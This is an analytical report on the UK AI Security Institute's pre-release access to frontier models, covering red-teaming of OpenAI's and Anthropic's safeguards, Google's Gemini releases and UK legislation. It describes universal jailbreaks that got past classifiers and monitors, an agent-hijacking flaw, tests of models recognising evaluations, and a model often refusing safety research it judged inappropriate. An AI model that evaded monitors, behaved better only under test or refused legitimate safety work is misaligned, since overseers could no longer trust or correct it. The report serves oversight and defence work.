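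Neither company would have broken its memorandum by agreeing. Anthropic had promised to continue a research collaboration and OpenAI had said that it might expand a partnership, and a company can do either while withholding a model. It is less certain whether agreeing would have broken any access agreement. If a contract had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 before release, the British government could have complained of a breach, but it made no such complaint in public and stressed its close work with the company. The most likely explanation is that no contract covered every new model, or that any contract allowed exceptions for requests from the US government. Alternatively, the British government may have known of a breach and decided that by complaining publicly it would lose more access than it regained.

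The Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding between the American and British governments, gave Britain few guarantees. Under one clause, AISI and its American counterpart were to cooperate by exchanging staff, working on standards and improving their understanding of the most advanced models. The clause does not require either country to let the other test a model at the same time.

A similar delay would be harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's memorandum, which promises AISI priority. But Google LLC is also an American company, and in the same document it agreed to support the Tech Prosperity Deal. If the White House made the same request of Google, the company would have to choose between granting it and keeping a promise to Britain that no court could enforce.

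## Tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025

None of the three memoranda explains what access AISI had in practice. The best public account comes from two of the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, described how AISI and the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the safeguards on the companies' models.

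The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had produced scores, but the 2025 work was mainly meant to improve the safeguards. AISI looked for weaknesses, the company fixed them, and AISI attacked the new version. In their two posts about this work, the companies disclosed much more about access than they had before, but they included very few results.

### What the testers could see

*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card of 17 July 2025, describes several layers of safeguards. ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user, was the first product that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model might help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checked whether each conversation concerned biology and, if so, passed the text to a monitor, a separate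 AI model that assessed whether the user should see it. OpenAI could also ban the accounts of users who kept making dangerous requests.

AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI expected that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use to them.

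| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic | What it let testers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished safeguards | Prototypes that were not public | Several early versions of its classifiers | Whether a weakness existed while the company could still fix it before launch |
| Less protected models | Helpful-only versions | A range from no protection to full safeguards | Whether an attack failed because of the model's training or because of another layer |
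| Signals from the filters | The monitor's written reasoning | The classifiers' scores | Why a filter had passed or blocked a text, or how close it came to doing so |
| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse and details of safeguard design | Content policy, safeguard design, reports and known weaknesses | What the safeguards were supposed to stop, and where to look for gaps |
| Control over the defences | Some safeguards and account bans switched off | Models with different levels of protection | How well each layer worked by itself |

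AISI could not have worked for months if the bans had stayed on. When OpenAI passed two days of its own contractors' test conversations to its enforcement staff, the staff banned the accounts of everyone who had been testing.

Testers also used Anthropic's helpful-only models to score harmful answers, as the US institute had in 2024. Neither company reported giving AISI the weights or letting it fine-tune a model.

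This access made the tests more efficient but less realistic. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning or the design documents, and so would have much more trouble finding some of the failures AISI found. AISI's successes may therefore overstate the danger to the public. But if testers with this much help find nothing, that is far more reassuring than a failed attack by an ordinary customer.

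### AISI's work with OpenAI

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI worked directly with OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI used AISI's findings to build special configurations for later tests.

AISI first tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks, which testers could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven and would send AISI the updated system for further testing. AISI had therefore not publicly confirmed that the repairs worked when the product went on sale.

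For GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training without making its answers worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one got past every layer and was still being patched when the card was published. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the same attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. Its September post does not mention that jailbreak.

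By September the total had reached more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This figure probably includes the seven attacks, so the two numbers should not be added together. OpenAI described several kinds of repair:

- It trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses.
- It strengthened the monitoring system and measured the improvement against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks.
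- It corrected faults in how it enforced its policies.
- It changed the product's configuration to close gaps through which harmful material could pass unchecked.

The last of these came from testing the whole product as a customer would use it, which OpenAI singled out as especially useful. Testing the model alone would have missed those gaps. The repairs applied to GPT-5 as well as ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI used the same classifier and monitor for both.

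OpenAI hired several other groups to attack GPT-5's biological safeguards. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on this and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three of the reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring, but it substantially reduced the quality of the answers. AISI was the only outside tester that OpenAI credited with a jailbreak that got past every layer without reducing the model's abilities. AISI also had more time and more inside information than the others, so it is unclear whether it succeeded because of better staff or better access.

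In the tests reported in July, both institutes used "specific queries provided by OpenAI", and the September post defines biological misuse by OpenAI's own policies. AISI was therefore checking whether the safeguards enforced the company's rules, not whether those rules covered the right things. In 2024, by contrast, AISI had tested Claude partly with requests it wrote itself.

### The US institute's work on ChatGPT agent

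According to OpenAI's post, the US institute examined in July 2025 whether an attacker could turn ChatGPT agent against its user. OpenAI gave the institute's staff early access so that they could learn how the system was built, and they attacked the product after its release.

The testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

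OpenAI did not credit AISI with any part in the US institute's exercise. Both exercises involved ChatGPT agent and appear in the same post, but AISI was trying to stop users from getting dangerous biological help from the product, while the US institute was trying to protect users from other people.

The US institute also tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, and both institutes tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not publish the results of those capability tests, and AISI was the only government tester it credited with finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards.

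### AISI's work on the Claude models

The two institutes' work is much harder to tell apart in Anthropic's case. In its post, Anthropic credits discoveries to "government red-teamers" without saying which government employed them or how many weaknesses they found. The post covers "the past year", during which the relationship grew from consultations into regular access at various stages of a model's development. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

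The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, and found weaknesses before and after release. In some cases the filters failed to recognise harmful material, and Anthropic patched them or improved their detection. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, and Anthropic fundamentally restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. That was the largest change either company attributed to government testing. Anthropic was still using a more recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the post.

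Anthropic also credited the institutes with questioning its wider assumptions, including how much evidence it needed to support its view of the risks and how it would respond to problems after release. This role is broader than checking filters against a company's rules, but Anthropic gave no example of an assumption it changed as a result.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that both institutes had independently tested Opus 4 before release. They tested it for dangerous abilities in hacking, acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not publish the institutes' findings.

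Anthropic's two accounts of government testing for Opus 4.1, released in August, are hard to reconcile. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" because the new model was only a small improvement. The September post lists Opus 4.1 among the models on which the institutes had tested classifiers "prior to deployment". Both can be true if the institutes tested the classifiers but not the model's abilities. But a reader of the post alone could easily conclude that British officials had examined Opus 4.1 itself before its release, which the card contradicts.

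AISI's later work on Claude examined the model's own conduct. It tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, could tell an evaluation from real use. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI found that, when asked to make this distinction, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at it compared with earlier models. In its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic used that result to interpret its own study of the model's internals, which had shown signs that the model increasingly treated test scenarios as artificial. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the model could already spot tests early in post-training and had since come to give more weight to recognising them.

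In November, AISI spent eight days testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic let AISI choose what to look for and printed the conclusions in AISI's own words. AISI concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it as an internal assistant. AISI found no sabotage, though the model often refused to help with safety research that it considered inappropriate. Opus 4.5 also remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test. The rate was 12.7% for Opus 4.5 and 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 when the models did not reason before answering, and 17.1% and 36.3% when they did.

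AISI called this result "initial evidence", noted that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested complicated the findings. Anthropic added that the released version mentioned being tested somewhat more often than the version AISI saw. The US institute separately tested whether Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and new biological threats.

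Eight days is much shorter than the months AISI spent on OpenAI's safeguards. Testers can keep working on filters between launches because filters carry over from one model to the next. They can study a new model's behaviour only once the model exists, when the company is usually close to releasing it.

### Agreements behind the tests

The posts also contain some of the best evidence that AISI had access agreements separate from the published memoranda. Anthropic wrote that the classifier tests took place under its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and OpenAI wrote that it was among the first companies to enter "voluntary agreements" with both. Either phrase could refer to a memorandum, but separate documents are more likely, because neither company's memorandum provides for access and OpenAI's dates from two months after AISI began its tests.

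Their terms remain unknown. OpenAI disclosed that it had given the US institute access to GPT-5 under a newly signed, updated agreement covering tests before and after release. It reported giving AISI access to the model too, but did not say what governed that access.

### Checking the companies' account

Almost everything known about this work comes from the companies, which chose what to publish and had reasons to present it well. Describing a dozen repaired faults makes a company look responsible. Neither company mentioned a fault that it had declined to repair, which would have reflected less well on it.

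AISI and its US counterpart confirmed only the outline of the companies' accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short note that accompanied the companies' posts, described the collaboration as successful and acknowledged the in-depth access, but gave no figures and referred readers to the companies' websites for the rest. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed "concrete security improvements" to research CAISI carried out in partnership with AISI, and referred readers to the same posts.

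This endorsement has some value because AISI had seen the systems, and the companies would have found it awkward to claim discoveries that AISI had not made. The account of access is the best-supported part, since AISI confirmed it in general terms. OpenAI is the only source for the number of reports and the quality of the repairs.

OpenAI wrote that, in AISI's view, the full safeguard system had been "substantially strengthened". AISI didn't publish that judgement itself, but it promoted the post containing it, so OpenAI is unlikely to have misrepresented it badly. By the end of the intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

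Even so, neither post supports the judgement with the share of harmful requests that succeeded under attack, a figure the 2024 report on Claude gave. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the July system card by the watchdog site AI Lab Watch's author, identified the resulting problem: after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that outside testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The reviewer also doubted that banning accounts would stop a determined user. This is a serious objection because OpenAI relied on bans to explain why AISI's complete bypass of GPT-5 was less alarming than it sounded.

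Research by the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly supports the companies' claim. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later model as the earlier one. The report also stated that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

### Who benefited from the work

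AISI said its purpose was to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The published results mostly concern the second aim.

The government nevertheless arguably learned a good deal. Both institutes tested what Opus 4 and GPT-5 could do before the public had them. Anthropic also promised both institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report on Opus 4, its own assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted companies to supply this kind of information. AISI's staff must also have learned things from months of weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers that appear in no report. They would also have learned how well the defences on widely used products worked, which a government worried about biological weapons needs to know.

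The argument for the other reading starts with what AISI was asked to do. In the work with AISI, OpenAI supplied the harmful questions, the rules and the prototypes, and used the results in its products. It also listed increased adoption of AI among the benefits. Neither post suggests that officials learned about the companies' next models or plans, which tests don't reveal.

OpenAI gave METR, another outside tester, information about GPT-5 that it did not report giving AISI, though it may have done so privately. METR spent three weeks on the model, and OpenAI gave it all the key background information it requested. This included assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it knew of no internal tools that drastically improved the model's performance, and that the results fitted the growth in computing power used for training. METR said this information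 made it much more confident in its conclusions. It also pointed out that some of the risks arise when a company uses a model internally, so if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed.

On this evidence, the safeguard work mainly helped the companies fix their products. The government learned how strong the defences were, and separately received largely unpublished information about what each new model could do. The work was still worthwhile, because nobody else can use a jailbreak that AISI finds and OpenAI closes, and the public benefits from that even if ministers are never told.

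It also gave the companies a practical reason to grant AISI access, which a request for information about their plans would not have. But a company that wants help fixing its safeguards can decide when they need fixing. Ticong pointed out that AISI could still look for faults after Mythos 5.1 was released, but it was too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

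## The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind released a major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before giving it to AISI. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI attack their unfinished safeguards. A year earlier, according to Politico, Google DeepMind had been the only developer to let AISI test an unreleased model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments Google made at a summit in Seoul. They complained mainly about secrecy, because they did not yet know when AISI had received the model.

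### What Google agreed to in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. (TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) both misdate the summit to February.) Sixteen companies accepted the commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government described them as "building on Bletchley agreements". More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

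The commitments are voluntary, but much more specific than the Bletchley statement. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework and to set the level of risk it would consider intolerable. In the extreme, it would not develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has four passages that bear on the dispute:

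- In the preamble, the companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- Under clause I, they will assess a model's risks at every stage, including "before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Under clause VII, they will provide "public transparency" on how they carry out the first six clauses, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share the details they cannot publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments.
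- Under clause VIII, they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed rather than Google DeepMind, so the home government was American. Clause I also mentions evaluations by other bodies that the companies' governments "deem appropriate", which could include AISI if the US government approved. As at Bletchley, Britain had helped arrange an agreement that did not entitle its own institute to see an American company's model before release.

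### The release and the safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published no information about safety tests. According to TIME, it made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within about a week. Google explained on X that it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson mentioned two kinds of internal test, one done as part of the model's development and the other by Google evaluators outside the development team. A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered when they asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the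 model. AISI had received earlier generations of Gemini.

The first safety document, a model card, appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time it published the card. His other explanation was that Google had finished the tests but now withheld the results until a model was available to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

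On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. Google had set danger levels for several kinds of harm and, well below each one, an alert threshold to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the danger levels, but it did reach an alert threshold for hacking. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

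By then the public had been using the model for more than a month. Google didn't date the tests in its summary of the results, so it may have known about the alert before the release or discovered it afterwards. Its method allowed for either. According to the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had already made the company confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a danger level. Bankston's suspicion is therefore plausible but unproven.

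The expanded card was also the first to mention "third party external testers". Google did not name them, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it published its own results but not theirs. The external tests filled a gap in chemistry, for which Google had not run the open-ended questions that it put to experts on the other subjects.

In late June, Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful AI, complained in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of the reports up to then had named the outside testers or disclosed whether any government was among them. The group had already held a street protest over the same complaint, which it had announced for 30 June in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

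### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI's British branch published the open letter to Demis Hassabis on 29 August. It had 60 signatories at the time and now has 63, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Of the 63, only 14 were members of the House of Commons, while 22 sat in the Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

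In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected that no safety report had accompanied the model, that the later card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI was involved. They made three demands:

- Google DeepMind should treat any publicly accessible model as deployed.
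- It should publish a timetable for its future safety reports.
- For each model, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that tested it, with the exact dates of their tests.

### When AISI received the model

TIME saw the letter before publication and asked Google about AISI again. This time, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, Google said it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

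This is good evidence, because Google had no reason to invent an embarrassing detail. In its general statement, which Nolan also reported, Google described "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That was true, but a reader who saw only that statement could easily conclude that AISI had tested the model before the public had it.

Google did not say when AISI received the model or what kind of access it had. AISI could have used the public product from the first day without Google's help, so "shared" ought to mean something more, such as access to a version with fewer safeguards. It is also unclear when the other three organisations began work. Others outside Google may have tested the model before release, even though AISI received access late.

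### Google's case

Google denied breaking any commitment. In April it called the suggestion "inaccurate", and in August it told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

Google's main argument was about what counts as a release. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests but had not published a model card because the model was experimental. The company released such versions in a limited way, collected users' feedback and improved the model before its production launch, when it would publish a card on the tests. It would publish a full technical report once for each family of models, after they became generally available. Gemini 2.0 Pro was in the same category, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* states that it "was released as an experimental model only".

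This argument is more serious than its critics allowed, because a detailed report on an early version may soon describe a model that nobody uses. Google had a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 May. Its score on one coding test rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while its score on a mathematics test fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. The Seoul commitments also do not define deployment or set a deadline for any report, so Google could reasonably claim some freedom to decide when its results were ready.

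The experimental release was not very limited. Some restrictions may have remained, since Kahn and Nolan wrote in mid-April of "some limitations" on what users could do with the preview. But if hundreds of millions of people can use a model, criminals can use it too, even if its developer calls it experimental.

Google's card further weakens the distinction. In a footnote to the May version, Google said that the model it now called "Experimental (03-25)" was the one it had previously called "Preview". The April card therefore covered the model already released in March. Google had published nothing on safety until the "experimental" model became a "preview", but the risk to the public had not changed.

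The definition also affects whether AISI's access counts as pre-deployment. If AISI received the model in April or May, Google could maintain that this was before deployment, which it defines as the production launch. But AISI exists partly to find dangers before the public is exposed to them, so the date that matters for its purposes is 25 March.

### Whether Google broke the commitments

The charge of late reporting is weak under the Seoul text. Google promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and limitations, and it did so within 22 days, although its first report gave little detail. The signatories would have had a better case under Google's White House commitments of July 2023. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing best. That wording leaves less room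 to exempt experimental models, although it too seems to have set no deadline.

Clause I does not clearly help the signatories either. Google says it assessed the risks before release, and the clause requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI recognised this and accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the clause.

PauseAI alleged an explicit violation of clause VIII, and this accusation is largely justified. Google had promised to explain how governments take part, "if at all", so it should have been able to say whether they had tested its most capable model. Journalists asked it directly in April, and it did not answer until late August. Google could respond that the clause sets no deadline, does not require a separate explanation for each model and does not specify who should receive it. The exception for commercial secrets belongs to clause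 VII, and in any case Google could have confirmed AISI's involvement with a public model without giving competitors anything useful.

Other developers were also late to report. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that year, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had chosen Google because of its proximity, as DeepMind is based in London.

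AISI's late access was more serious for the British government than the missing documentation, but none of the Seoul clauses prohibited late access. Google could have met every commitment cited in the letter by publishing a complete safety report on 25 March and stating in it that AISI would receive the model the following week.

### Gemini 3

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, according to The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025). In Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. They described this access in the past tense on the day of release, so AISI must have had the model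 before the public did.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 18 November 2025, "in preview" |
| First model card | 22 days later | Same day |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | 34 days later | Same day |
| AISI's access | After release | Before release |
| Google's confirmation of AISI's access | August, after five months | Same day |

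At launch, Google also published a separate paper on the most severe risks. The Stack reported that, according to the paper, Gemini 3 Pro's answers on biology and chemistry were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web. On tests related to deception, the model did not consistently score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often scored lower. Google held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, for a few more weeks so that safety testers could examine it.

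In its launch post for Gemini 3 Pro, Google did not disclose how long AISI had the model, whether AISI received a version without safeguards, or what AISI found. Anthropic did disclose how long AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 and what it found. Google's account establishes that AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but not that it had enough access for a thorough test.

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model entered preview, after an experimental release to the public. It also published the Gemini 3 Pro card at preview, but that model had no earlier experimental release to the public, so the card came out on the first day. Google may therefore not have changed its view of what counts as a release.

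### Whether the letter made a difference

Gemini 3 came out less than three months after the letter. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the group's work, says that Google "notably" gave AISI access before release "a couple of months after the letter was published". The review does not claim outright that the letter was the cause, but an automated summary posted beneath it credited the letter with at least part of the change.

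The letter may have contributed, since it embarrassed a London company and came from politicians of more than ten parties, but other explanations are also plausible. AISI had received earlier Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse from Google's usual practice. The press had been criticising the company since April. Google also added Gemini 3 to its search engine on the day of release, which gave it more reason to finish its checks in advance. Google DeepMind was presumably still negotiating the memorandum it agreed with the government in December, and withholding a flagship model from AISI during those talks would have been awkward. Google has not publicly attributed the change to the letter, and outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed without the company's internal records.

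The evidence for a smaller effect is stronger. In April, Google would not tell Fortune whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, TIME had a copy of the letter when it asked Google, and Google admitted that AISI had received the model late.

Google met only some of the signatories' demands when it released Gemini 3. It named AISI and three other testers, but in the launch post it did not give the dates of their tests, set a timetable for future reports or accept that making a model publicly accessible counts as deploying it. Google remained free to release another model as an experiment and give AISI access afterwards.

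## The plan to make access a legal duty

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By the start of December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them, and AISI could test only what developers chose to share. That autumn the government lost early access to several American models. It had no legal power to require access, and regained it by lobbying Washington.

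### What Labour promised

In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle said a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. He also wanted developers to report when they intended to train models beyond certain capabilities, and to test those models under independent oversight.

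The June 2024 manifesto was less specific, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* described the party's wider position as putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law without disrupting the existing codes. The Bletchley statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model, so copying it into law unchanged would have achieved little for AISI.

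In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected it to announce a bill similar to the European Union's AI Act. Bird & Bird found no further detail about the legislation in the government's briefing notes.

In November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would make the voluntary agreements with developers legally binding. The same month, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) reviewed its first year and announced that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. AISI expected this to give developers "long-term clarity on how they should work with us", and to give the institute the power and independence it needed.

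A statutory footing means an Act of Parliament establishes a body and sets out its functions, so ministers cannot abolish it without changing the law. This does not automatically give the body power to demand anything from a company. In January 2025 the government said a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers may therefore have been planning binding rules for companies alongside a permanent institute that still relied on their consent.

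### What the bill would have required

The public descriptions left out most of what a developer would have needed to know. Ministers spoke of a "handful" of companies, but Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that Labour had not confirmed which ones. Ministers also referred to the "most powerful" models without setting a threshold, such as an amount of training compute. They did not say how long before release a company would have to act, or what penalty it would face for refusing.

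It was also unclear what the duty would require. Kyle's code concerned test data, meaning the results of a company's own tests. These would show officials what the company had found, but AISI would need access to the model itself to check the findings or look for dangers the company had missed.

The Guardian gave the clearest account of a duty to provide models in June 2025, when it reported that Labour had first planned a short bill requiring companies to give AISI their models for testing. By then, the government had put the bill aside.

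### How the bill slipped

Ministers were expected to have a draft ready by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's March 2026 column *The upcoming King's Speech*. None appeared. In January 2025 the government agreed with MPs that Britain needed a law specifically for AI and promised to consult on its proposals "shortly".

In February The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align their policy with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would take at least another year.

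The first explanation relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the government's other decisions in 2025, when it was seeking investment from American AI companies and had dropped "Safety" from AISI's name. The second is easier to confirm. Parliament was already arguing over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the issue dominated the final exchanges between the two Houses over a separate data bill. By adding copyright to the AI bill, Kyle tied a fairly narrow testing measure to one of the most contested questions in technology policy.

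The Computer Weekly column recorded another promise of a consultation in late 2025 and found that none had followed by March 2026. It also noted that the government accepted that frontier AI needed primary legislation, which only Parliament can pass.

### Where things stood in late 2026

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that ministers would "of course" look at regulation if it became the better way to protect the public, but that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Less than a month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

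The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Act. It also wanted a statutory body that could test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026).

Some members of Parliament wanted to go much further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defined by a system's capacity to undermine human authorities and so seriously damage national security. The bill would also have required the government to monitor "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support the bill, but the government told them it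 was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

At the Labour conference, Narayan gave his own reason for not legislating. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed work usually risks a civil claim from the owners. Narayan's argument is in any case irrelevant to access, because AISI needs to examine models that American companies train abroad, and British copyright law does not help it get them.

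On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI could again test the leading models before release. The White House had dropped its request that American authorities test new models first. Narayan told Bloomberg he was confident about the latest generation, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list all the other models.

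In the same speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later ministers made a more definite proposal, to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment much more widely, as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and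 test their platforms.

If Smith is right, this would be the closest the government had come to a legal power over access. But investigating an incident is different from testing a model before release, and much would depend on the later regulations. Neither account describes a general duty to submit new models to AISI.

Liam Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report devotes a section to the lack of statutory powers for model access, one of ten gaps it identifies in British safeguards. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a new regulator, separate from AISI, could delay or prohibit a release.

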